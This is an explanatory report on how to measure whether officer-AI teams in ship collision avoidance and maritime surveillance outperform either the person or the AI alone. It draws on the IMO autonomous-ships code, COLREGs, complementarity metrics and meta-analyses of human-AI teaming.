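# Measuring whether human-AI teams outperform either alone in maritime operations

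## What do people and AI each do in maritime operations?

A human-AI team in maritime operations is a person and AI software working on the same navigation or surveillance task, usually with the person accountable for the outcome. The person may be the officer of the watch, who is in charge of a ship's bridge for a few hours at a time, a remote operator ashore, or a naval or coastguard operator following traffic on a screen. The software's role may range from only detecting ships in camera images to steering the vessel.

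Arguments for using AI in maritime operations often start from accident figures. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites estimates that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions. These estimates count the collisions that people failed to prevent and leave out those they did prevent, so they don't show how software would have performed in the same waters. Finding that out requires testing people and software on the same work.

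### One crossing encounter

In a hypothetical case, a cargo ship is heading due north at 12 knots in clear weather, with one officer on the bridge. A second ship, heading due west at the same speed, appears on the starboard (right-hand) bow. The officer can look out the window and check three instruments.

Radar measures another ship's range and bearing, and a tracking function calculates its course and speed from successive echoes. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's name, size, position, course and speed by radio. It can identify the other ship, which radar cannot, but only if that ship transmits accurate data. The electronic chart (ECDIS) shows the ship's own position and planned route over the charted depths, usually with the AIS targets on top. These instruments fail in different ways. A small wooden boat may return a poor echo and carry no AIS, while a ship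 with a faulty satellite receiver will keep broadcasting a wrong position. Part of the officer's skill is noticing when two sources conflict.

The officer reads the closest point of approach (CPA), where the two ships will be nearest to each other, from radar or AIS data. If **r** and **v** are the other ship's position and velocity relative to the officer's ship, the time left until the CPA is t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|², and the distance at that moment is |**r** + t**v**|. For example, suppose the other ship starts 6.0 nautical miles east and 6.4 north of the officer's ship and, relative to it, moves 12 nautical miles west and 12 south each hour. The ships will be closest after 31 minutes, with the other ship crossing just ahead, at a distance of 0.28 nautical miles, or roughly 520 metres, which is very close for large ships.

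Both numbers assume that neither ship changes course or speed, so they change abruptly if the other ship turns for a buoy or to pick up a pilot. The officer therefore also watches the compass bearing. Under Rule 7 of the COLREGs, the international collision regulations, a bearing that does not appreciably change is a sign of collision risk. In the example, the bearing shifts by about one degree in eleven minutes, while the range falls from 8.8 to 5.7 miles.

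Under Rule 15, as quoted in the textbook extract *RULE 11*, the ship that has the other on her own starboard side must now keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. This makes the officer's ship the give-way ship, and her action must be early and substantial. If the officer turns 30 degrees to starboard after those eleven minutes, the predicted CPA increases to about 1.7 miles (ignoring the time the turn takes) and the ship passes astern of the other. Rule 8, as given in OpenJurist's *Part B*, requires the officer to keep checking that the action is working until the other ship is "finally past and clear". The ship returns to her route only after that.

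The other ship, called the stand-on ship, must at first keep its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict its movements. It may act once it is apparent that the give-way ship is not doing enough, and must act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) described this requirement to act as a change from the earlier rules. These rules apply only when the ships are in sight of one another. In fog, a separate rule applies and neither ship is the stand-on ship.

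These rules do not define "early", "substantial" or "safe" as specific distances or times. A programmer has to choose those numbers, and so does a researcher who wants to mark an officer's manoeuvre as right or wrong.

### Where AI can enter the encounter

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. In its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a "control action" can be acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, or carrying out the decision. AI can be used for each of these.

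At the first stage, software detects and classifies targets. Zhang and colleagues describe day and night cameras, laser ranging, neural networks for object recognition, and software that merges the streams in real time. On the bridge, the software might draw a box around a dim light and label it "fishing vessel", perhaps before the officer has noticed the light. A warning system also assesses which targets are dangerous. An ordinary CPA alarm does this with two thresholds, while a more capable system can predict where the other ship is likely to turn and rank several dangers at once.

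The next stage is recommending a manoeuvre. Tracking radars have long let an officer try out a manoeuvre on the screen and see the resulting closest point of approach. A recommending system does the search itself and proposes a manoeuvre, such as turning 30 degrees to starboard immediately. Everything up to and including this stage is a decision aid, because the ship doesn't manoeuvre until the officer acts.

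Under supervised autonomy, the software turns the ship unless a human supervisor stops it. If the supervisor is inattentive, the software's choice goes ahead, good or bad, whereas an inattentive officer using a decision aid leaves the ship on its old course, whatever the advice was.

The supervisor may be on the bridge or in a remote operations centre away from the ship. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, where the operator handles the ship in real time, from remote supervision, where the operator watches and steps in only when necessary. Some supervisors assess the navigational picture and decide whether to take over, while others stand by until the system asks for help. Studies need to specify which of these jobs the supervisor did, because "a human supervised the AI" could describe either.

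Seafarers expect both help and harm from AI. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch, who looked at still images of two ship encounters with and without an AI assistant's output. Respondents valued support for situation awareness and for the confidence of young officers. They feared faulty sensor input, jamming, and juniors who never learn to judge traffic. They mostly disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do (a median of 2 on a five-point scale), and their trust was about the same in the clear encounter and the ambiguous one. But the assistant was never wrong in this survey and nobody had to steer, so the answers show people's attitudes toward the assistant but not how well they would perform with it.

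### Picking out a suspicious vessel

A naval or coastal operator uses some of the same instruments to find the ship that warrants a radio call, a patrol aircraft or a boarding. The screen may show hundreds of tracks, nearly all of them ships on lawful business. The cues are mostly unusual behavior, such as a ship that stops transmitting AIS, a tanker that loiters far from any port, or a supposed trawler that never slows down to fish. AI can learn what ordinary traffic looks like and rank the exceptions for the operator.

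Identifying suspicious ships is harder to test than collision avoidance. No rules like the COLREGs define what makes a ship suspicious, and authorities cannot board every ship their operators let pass, so they may never learn whether a given track was innocent.

The data are changing too. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), its Maritime Safety Committee approved amendments in May 2026 that would give coastal states free standard reports from the long-range ship-tracking system. The committee is to consider adopting them in December. It also allowed the use of the VHF data exchange system, which is related to AIS but more secure because it adds authentication to make false identities and positions harder to broadcast. IMO expects the rules for the VHF system to take effect on 1 January 2028.

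### Degrees of autonomy and the new code

People in the industry often describe autonomous ships by four degrees. The definitions below follow IMO's *Autonomous shipping*.

| Degree | Who is aboard | Who or what controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, ready to take control | The seafarers, with automated processes and decision support; some operations may run unsupervised at times |
| Two | Seafarers, available to take control | An operator at another location |
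| Three | No seafarers | An operator at another location |
| Four | Not stated in the definition | The ship's operating system, which decides and acts by itself |

IMO drew up the degrees of autonomy for a review of its existing treaties. The marine insurer West P&I points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* that they are not mandatory. They are also not a hierarchy, since one ship could operate at several degrees in a single voyage, as PortNews reported at the time. They are a poor guide for testing a human-AI team because they mainly record where the people are. A crewed ship of degree one might carry a simple warning device, or software that steers through a whole crossing encounter while an officer supervises.

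*Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (Shahbakhsh, 2026) stresses that the adopted Code instead deals with functions and operations, so on one ship collision avoidance may be autonomous while another function is remotely operated and a third still needs people aboard. This suits an experimenter better, since an experiment also tests one function at a time.

IMO adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships. It does not cover warships or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO plans to develop the text of a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code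 for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gave 2028 as the earliest date for a mandatory version, but IMO's roadmap sets that year for developing the text.

Before then, states and companies are to report how the voluntary Code works in practice during an "experience-building phase". The committee ran out of time to design this phase in May and will return to it at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

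The IMO Code calls for one human master to be responsible for the ship at any time, in every mode of operation. The master should be aboard if other people are, but may otherwise be ashore. Crew and remote operators in charge should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions as appropriate, and override it through a simple, immediate control that is independent of the system. They should also have "ample time" and enough information to build situation awareness, and be prepared at all times to take over an autonomous function without risk to the task.

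That last provision assumes that operators can take over when needed, but it does not specify how much time is "ample". An operator who has watched an uneventful screen for three hours may be unable to take over a crossing encounter with six minutes left. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding human-automation interaction to the Code, but the committee deferred the subject to the experience-building phase.

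The basic criterion for approving a ship under the Code is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. A company can meet it by comparing its supervised system with an ordinary crewed ship, without finding out how the system performs when nobody intervenes.

### Ships already in service

Crewless ships are still rare. *Autonomous Ships*, from the shipowners' association BIMCO, describes vessels working in coastal waters, on inland waterways and in the offshore sector of several countries, and says most are remotely controlled. The Maritime Executive names the *Zhi Fei* as the first ship to complete a fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage, and Zhang and colleagues name Norway's *Yara Birkeland* as the first fully electric autonomous container ship. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project has run trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. None of these descriptions includes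 how often a person intervened, so they don't show how much of the performance was due to the software.

Industry expectations have moved the same way. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, sees attention shifting from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. If so, human-AI teams are becoming the default, and their value is harder to judge from a record of safe voyages than that of people or AI alone.

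An owner fitting out a ship's bridge, a navy staffing an operations room and a regulator approving a remote centre each have to choose between the person, the AI and the two together. A trial that leaves out one of these three options can lead to the wrong decision. If officers resolve 80 of 100 test encounters safely on their own and 88 with an AI's advice, the owner would probably buy the system. But if the AI alone would have resolved 93, the officers and AI together resolved five fewer than the AI would have alone. If a trial instead tests only the officers alone, who resolve 80, and the AI alone, which resolves 93, a navy might take the operator out of the loop. Yet a well-designed team could have resolved 96 and shown complementarity, which means beating both the person and the AI.

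## What does it mean for a team to outperform either alone?

In the earlier example, officers alone resolved 80 of 100 encounters safely, officers with an AI's advice 88, and the AI alone 93. Researchers usually express such results as losses. A loss is any score where lower is better, such as the share of encounters that end unsafely or the average error in a predicted passing distance. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compare three average losses over the same set of cases: L(human) for the person alone, L(AI) for the AI alone and L(team) for the two together. The team achieves complementarity if

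L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

and the gain is the right-hand side minus the left. Augmentation only requires L(team) < L(human).

In the example, the loss is 0.20 for the officers, 0.07 for the AI and 0.12 for the team. The team shows augmentation because its loss is lower than the officers'. It doesn't show complementarity because its loss is higher than the AI's, which is the smaller of the two separate losses. The gain is therefore 0.07 − 0.12 = −0.05. A team that resolved 96 encounters would have a loss of 0.04 and a gain of 0.03.

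A team that ties with its better member does not show complementarity. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians averaged 28.97 points alone and 33.62 with an AI's help, while the AI alone averaged 33.80. With just five clinical cases, the researchers could not distinguish the assisted physicians' score from the AI's, so the result supports only augmentation, meaning that physicians did better with the AI than without it.

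All three losses must come from the same cases and the same score. If the officers alone faced clear weather and the team faced fog, part of the difference would be due to the weather. The choice of score can also change the conclusion, since a team may pass other ships more safely than either partner and still decide more slowly than the AI.

Authors use different names for these outcomes. Many call complementarity "synergy". Some health-care researchers distinguish weak from strong complementarity and, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, find the weak kind common and the strong kind rare. A headline reporting "complementarity" may therefore mean only that the AI helped the person.

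### Better on average or better in every case

The definition above compares averages. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter benchmark, which takes the better partner's result in each case and then averages those results. Suppose an officer has a loss of 0 in one encounter and 4 in another, and the AI has the reverse, so each averages 2. A team with a loss of 1 in both encounters beats both partners on average but falls short of the stricter benchmark, because in each encounter one partner alone would have had a loss of 0.

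Ferrario proves that a team can never beat the stricter benchmark if its answer is always either the human's or the AI's. An officer who can only accept the AI's manoeuvre or keep their own can at best match that benchmark, and only by choosing the better of the two every time.

Ferrario recommends this benchmark where individual errors matter, as in safety-critical monitoring. It shows how much better a team could do. But nobody knows before an encounter whether the officer or the AI will be right, so a shipowner can only choose between officers, AI and a team. The averages are the right comparison for that choice.

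### What experiments up to 2023 found

The best-known evidence comes from outside shipping. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together.

The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), adjusted slightly for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team averaged 2.3 points below its comparison. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

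| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human alone was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

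The average team showed augmentation but did worse than its better partner. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero and it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

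Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks contain routine parts that the AI can fill in while the person supplies the judgment. A later study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, fits that idea. Health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity, and an estimated 85% of ratings for physician-revised AI drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised AI texts. Most of the work in this report is closer to the decision tasks. An officer choosing whether to give way, or an operator deciding whether a track is suspicious, has few options and no draft to improve.

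The relative strength of the human and the AI mattered even more than the type of task. One experiment kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same but varied the material. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the human made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pooled data are not enough to test this explanation.

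The averages are a weak guide to any particular bridge system because an estimated 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that one partner cannot do alone. On a ship, these could include choosing a manoeuvre when the AI is only a detection system.

Some of the shortfall may also come from how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, no practice trials and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations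 and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), though its interval included zero.

No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten studies may explain the difference. The feedback explanation is still plausible at sea, where an officer sees that two ships passed clear of each other but rarely learns whether another manoeuvre would have been better.

### What newer syntheses add

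The 2024 figures describe AI systems that are now more than three years old. The figures may also have varied within the period they cover, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor by the same researchers, used AI agents to search for, screen and extract data from experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments shrank the second gap to g = −0.20.

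Only 171 of the 1,955 results, under 9%, included the AI alone. The rest could show augmentation, but not complementarity or its absence. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over people alone, so the augmentation figure may be too high.

Teams that divided the work between the human and the AI did better on both comparisons. Usually, both partners make the whole decision and the human picks an answer. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that divided the work, too few to tell whether this helps. The newer result is still exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

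Checks on the automation are somewhat reassuring. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions it rechecked, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. However, the samples were small, and the authors did the human checks themselves. For ships, the scope is a bigger limitation. The new analysis excludes rule-based decision aids and simple predictive models, so it leaves out anything like a CPA alarm. The generative systems it covers have little in common with software that tracks vessels or computes an avoiding turn.

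Reviews of medicine, where professionals make high-stakes decisions, show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Juniors benefited more than seniors, according to the abstract quoted in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, in studies of clinicians using language models, the team did not consistently beat the AI alone.

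These results from other fields don't establish how human-AI teams perform on a ship's bridge. Teams elsewhere usually outperform the human alone but not the AI alone, so a claim of complementarity on the bridge needs its own evidence comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the team.

### Why a stronger AI raises the bar

As an AI improves, it becomes the better partner and therefore the one the team has to outperform. The team's possible gain also shrinks, because it can't exceed the better partner's loss. If the AI fails in 7 of 100 encounters, the team can succeed in at most 7 more.

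The officer can also make the team worse by overruling good advice. Suppose the officer wrongly overrules 5% of the AI's good proposals and follows the rest. If the AI is right in 93 of 100 encounters, the team loses four or five of those, so the officer has to correct at least five of the seven bad proposals for the team to outperform the AI. If the AI is right in only 70, the officer, who resolves 80 alone, is the better partner, and the team has to beat 80. Wrongly overruling 5% of the good proposals now loses three or four encounters, so the officer has to correct at least 14 of the 30 bad ones. That is just under half, a smaller share than the five out of seven needed with the stronger AI.

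People may also correct an AI less often when it performs much better than they do. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which analyses seven clinical case studies, calls this a "dominance trap". The team's performance then moves toward the AI's own, and the team keeps the AI's mistakes. How many of those mistakes the human could catch depends on how much the two partners' errors overlap.

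A result applies only to the version of the AI that was tested. If a supplier updates its collision-avoidance software, a team that outperformed the old version alone may do worse than the new one alone, even if the officers perform exactly as before. The AI-alone condition is often the easiest to repeat because it needs no participants.

### When "human alone" is a whole bridge team

So far we have treated the human as one person. But the officer of the watch may share the bridge with a lookout and, in difficult waters, with the master and a pilot (a local expert who boards to guide the ship). The "human alone" is then a group whose members already check each other's work.

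Most formal work on complementarity assumes one human and one AI. Ferrario extends it to any number of people and systems, each with a role, and treats the order of combining their judgments as part of the design. For example, an assistant and an expert may agree on an answer before consulting the AI, or the assistant may consult the AI first and bring the expert the answer they reached with it. On a bridge, the lookout might report a light to the officer, who then checks the AI's classification, or the AI might label the light before either person speaks.

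The order in which team members combine their estimates can change the result, but it doesn't have to. Ferrario proves that when members combine numerical estimates by weighted averaging, regrouping the same sequence of members can give the same final answer if the weights change to match. Suppose the lookout and officer average their estimates of a ship's distance, and then average the result with the AI's estimate. The lookout and officer each get a quarter of the total weight, and the AI gets half. Combining the officer's and AI's estimates first gives the same answer if the officer gets one third of the weight in that step, the AI gets two thirds, and the lookout then gets a quarter of the total. People on a watch don't apply fixed weights, so an experimenter should still keep the order constant or vary it deliberately.

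Ferrario's baseline is harder to accept for ships. It compares the whole group with its best single member, human or AI. Imagine that, of 100 encounters, the officer alone leaves 20 unsafe, the master 16, the pilot 14 and the AI 12. Working together without the AI, the three people leave 9 unsafe, and with it they leave 11. The full group beats its best single member, 11 against 12, so on averages it passes. Yet adding the AI made the bridge worse. A sensible test for a crewed ship is

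L(bridge team with AI) < min{L(bridge team without AI), L(AI)}.

The framework also assumes that every team member answers the same question about the same cases. A lookout who reports lights but never chooses a manoeuvre cannot be scored separately on collision avoidance, which is another reason to measure the people as a group.

The baseline should be the crew the ship would carry without the AI. If an owner wants the AI to replace the lookout, the fair comparison is between an officer with the AI and an officer with a lookout. Testing against an officer alone would credit the AI with work the lookout used to do. Similarly, a study of one navigator at a console can only show whether the AI helps in that setting.

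### Is a team that beats both partners reliable?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán object to treating complementarity as the gold standard. They argue that it is evidence that the team's way of working is reliable, but evidence that further facts can overturn. In their view, a passenger or regulator has good reason to accept a team's decision if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. Having outperformed both partners in the past supports the belief that the process does so, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for that belief.

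A team can be reliable without complementarity, which means outperforming both the officer and the AI working alone. If the AI never errs, no team can do better, but an officer who always follows it is still part of a very reliable process. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee that a team is safe, because it only compares the team with its members. If an officer alone resolves 40 of 100 encounters and an AI alone resolves 45, a team that resolves 50 achieves complementarity but still fails too often to be allowed near a harbour. A good average can also hide a group of cases, such as small boats at night, in which the team does worse than either partner.

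Ferrario and colleagues add that the definition ignores the resources that working together takes. They call complementarity efficient only if the gain exceeds λ × c, where c measures those resources and λ is the smallest gain per unit of c that the institution will accept. If a team's gain is 0.03 and each encounter takes two more minutes of the officer's attention, an owner who demands at least 0.02 per minute would reject the arrangement, because 0.03 is less than 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. Different owners may reasonably set different values of λ, so a claim of efficiency means little without the value used.

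They also want regulators to consider other evidence, including validation under the intended conditions, operator training, monitoring and the handling of software updates. They advise against making complementarity a legal requirement, because companies would then optimise for a yes-or-no comparison and neglect the other evidence.

The objection is sound for approving a ship, where absolute safety has to come first. It is weaker against using the three-condition test to choose between options that are all safe enough. Evaluators cannot tell from training records and update procedures whether the officer improves on the AI, or the AI on the officer, so they have to measure each alone.

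### When augmentation is enough

Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* goes further, arguing that in medicine the relevant question is whether physicians perform better with AI than without it, because regulators require human oversight anyway. The same reasoning applies to an owner whose ship must have a qualified officer in charge of the watch. If the AI raises that officer's safe encounters from 80 to 88, it is worth having, even though the AI alone would have managed 93.

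Rules that make a human responsible, such as the IMO Code's rule on the master, do not always require that person to make each decision. Where the rules permit supervised autonomy for collision avoidance, the owner can choose between that and a decision aid. Comparing the officer's performance with and without advice is not enough to make that choice, so the AI's performance alone becomes relevant again.

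The AI-alone result is useful even where the law forbids acting on it. The gap between the team's 88 and the AI's 93 means that, on balance, the officers did worse than if they had followed the software's advice. A designer could try to recover some of those five encounters by changing the display, the training or when the advice appears. The owner would also need the AI-alone result if regulators later allowed the software to handle open-sea crossings unsupervised.

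## Where can a gain over the better partner come from?

A team can beat its better partner only if that partner is sometimes wrong where the other is right, or if the two together find an answer that neither had alone. If an AI gets every encounter right that the officer does, and some others as well, the officer's judgement adds nothing and the team does best by following the AI. Even if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, the team still has to work out which of them is right when they disagree.

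### Why officers and AI make different mistakes

Officers hear things over the radio that the software may never receive. *What is your intention?* (Bailey, Winchester and Ellis, 2025) analyses 1,431 ship-to-ship radio conversations that researchers noted down at Dover between 2004 and 2007. In one, two ships were meeting head-on, and Rule 14 of the COLREGs required both to turn to starboard and pass port to port. One officer proposed the opposite because a small ship to starboard was in the way, and the other agreed. Software that predicts turns from the rules would have been wrong here, but an officer listening to the radio would have known what the ships had agreed.

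The radio can also mislead. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised against using it to discuss collision avoidance, because officers may call the wrong ship, misunderstand what they agreed or act too late. Bailey and colleagues found examples of all three problems.

Officers also learn how local traffic behaves. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report*, on a close encounter between a yacht and a scheduled ferry, warns of "local habits that undermine COLREGs compliance". An officer who crosses the same strait every day may know that a certain ferry rarely gives way. *Safe Vessel Operations* notes that navigators' usual ways of avoiding collisions may differ greatly from the legal reading of the rules.

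Some local knowledge is about how the water behaves. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe describes a great-grandfather who captained a coastal steamer in the 1930s. In a westerly storm off Islandsberg in Sweden, the captain could find smooth water 40 to 50 metres from the cliff, where the incoming and reflected waves cancelled each other out. Porathe leaves open whether software could take over that kind of experience.

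Unlike a navigator, an AI can follow every target at once and doesn't tire or look away. *Outlook for Navigation* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) compared a camera-based system with navigators on Danish ferries, who wore glasses that recorded where they looked. In daylight, the software registered an object an average of 24 seconds before the navigator first looked at it. Some navigators may have seen the object on radar first, which the glasses could not detect. In a separate check on labelled images, the software mistook distant land and clouds for ships and missed 54 of 82 distant buoys. A navigator is unlikely to mistake a cloud for a ship, so the two had different weaknesses.

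Newer systems miss much less. Orca AI reports that in a 2026 trial of its own camera system with the classification society Lloyd's Register, the system detected 98.6% of 739 relevant targets, and 94% of its detections were correct. Some of the small craft it found had no meaningful radar signature. According to Marine Link, the trial took place on a container ship during a five-day voyage through some of the Mediterranean's busiest shipping lanes.

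These rates describe the AI alone, which missed about ten targets. If the officer would have seen those ten, the two together could have missed none, but if the same haze hid them from both, the officer would not have improved detection.

### Eight possible outcomes

An experimenter can trace a gain to its source by recording, for each encounter, whether the officer alone, the AI, and the team's final decision were each right. Campagner and colleagues set out the eight possible combinations.

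The table applies them to a new example of 100 encounters, in which the officer alone resolves 80 safely and the AI alone resolves 88. Both are right in 72 encounters, only the AI in 16, only the officer in 8, and neither in 4. Teams A and B differ only in how often the officer keeps a correct judgement when the AI disagrees.

| Officer alone | AI alone | Final decision | What happened | Team A | Team B |
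|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Both were right and the team kept their answer | 72 | 72 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The team abandoned a shared correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The officer accepted correct advice | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The officer rejected correct advice (under-reliance) | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The officer kept a correct judgement | 5 | 3 |
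| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The officer gave up a correct judgement (over-reliance) | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The team found an answer that neither had | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody found the right answer | 4 | 4 |

Team A scores 72 + 12 + 5 = 89, one more than the AI, and Team B scores 72 + 12 + 3 = 87, one less.

A perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either partner has it, would score 72 + 16 + 8 = 96. This is Ferrario's stricter benchmark, and no team can beat it just by choosing between the two partners' answers. But Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team may also settle on an answer neither partner proposed. For example, if the officer wants to hold course and the AI recommends a turn, they might slow down instead. That could be the right answer in some of the four encounters that both partners get wrong.

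The rule for beating the AI follows from comparing the two scores. Encounters that the AI and the team both get right add equally to each score, so they cancel out. The team's score then has only the AI errors that it corrected, and the AI's score has only the correct answers that the team spoiled. The team therefore beats the AI if and only if

AI errors corrected > correct AI answers spoiled

Team A corrects five AI errors and spoils four correct AI answers. Team B corrects three and spoils four. In the same way, the team beats the human if and only if

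human errors corrected > correct human answers spoiled

Team A corrects 12 of the officer's errors and makes three correct judgements wrong, so it scores nine more than the officer's 80. Team B also corrects 12 but makes five correct judgements wrong, so it scores seven more. Both teams show augmentation, but only Team A shows complementarity.

Under these rules, some teams cannot beat the AI. Suppose the officer rejects the AI's correct advice in half of the 16 encounters where only the AI is right. The team then gets eight encounters wrong that the AI alone would have got right. The officer can correct only eight AI errors, so even if the officer keeps every correct judgement, the team can only tie with the AI.

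Accepting advice at a constant rate can't make the team better than the AI either. If the officer accepts a share p of the AI's advice in disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, the team scores 72 + 16p + 8(1 − p) = 80 + 8p, which never exceeds the AI's 88. To beat the AI, the officer has to accept correct advice sufficiently more often than wrong advice. In these disagreements, Team A accepts 75% of the correct advice and 38% of the wrong advice. Team B accepts 75% and 63%, which is too small a difference.

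### The "dominance trap" in clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted the eight outcomes in seven clinical studies. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below, calculated from those counts, cover only the cases where one partner was right and the other wrong.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Correct advice accepted | Own correct answer kept |
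|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

The team beat both partners in three studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was the better partner and the team performed between the two. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to the dominance trap, in which people correct a strong AI less often.

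The counts suggest instead that the team lost to the AI in four of the studies mainly because clinicians relied on it too little. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they accepted the AI's only 16% to 41% of the time. They kept 85% to 91% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, a higher share than in two of the three successful studies. Even if they had kept all of them, the team would still have lost to the AI in three of the four studies. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made the under-reliance worse.

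In the bleeding study, for example, only the AI was right in 1,025 readings, and only the clinician was right in 485. Clinicians rejected the AI's correct advice in 649 of the 1,025. Correcting every AI error in the 485 would not have made up for this.

The colitis result suggests that a gain can also come from clinicians taking a second look. The team got 70 more readings right than the clinicians' first answers. More than half of that gain came from readings where the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first but the final decision was right, after subtracting those where both were right at first but the final decision was wrong. The AI had not supplied the correct answer in the readings that both first got wrong.

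This evidence does not come from a controlled comparison of strong and weak AIs. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI systems, and the X-ray study, which had the largest gain, used only 12 images.

### How shared mistakes lower the ceiling

The perfect chooser's score depends on how often both partners are wrong at once. Researchers describe this overlap with the error correlation, ρ, which is positive when the two tend to fail on the same cases and zero when their errors are unrelated. If the human's error rate is h and the AI's is m, the share of cases that both get wrong is

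hm + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m))

In the 100-encounter example, h is 0.20, m is 0.12 and both are wrong in 0.04 of cases, so ρ is about 0.12. The perfect chooser would score 97.6 if the errors were unrelated and 92.4 if ρ were 0.4. The highest ρ possible with these error rates is about 0.74. At that value, the officer is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, so the perfect chooser would score 88, the same as the AI alone.

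On a ship, an officer and an AI that use the same source of information can make the same mistakes. If both rely on AIS and another vessel broadcasts a wrong position, both will misjudge the encounter. The officer may even feel more confident because the AI agrees.

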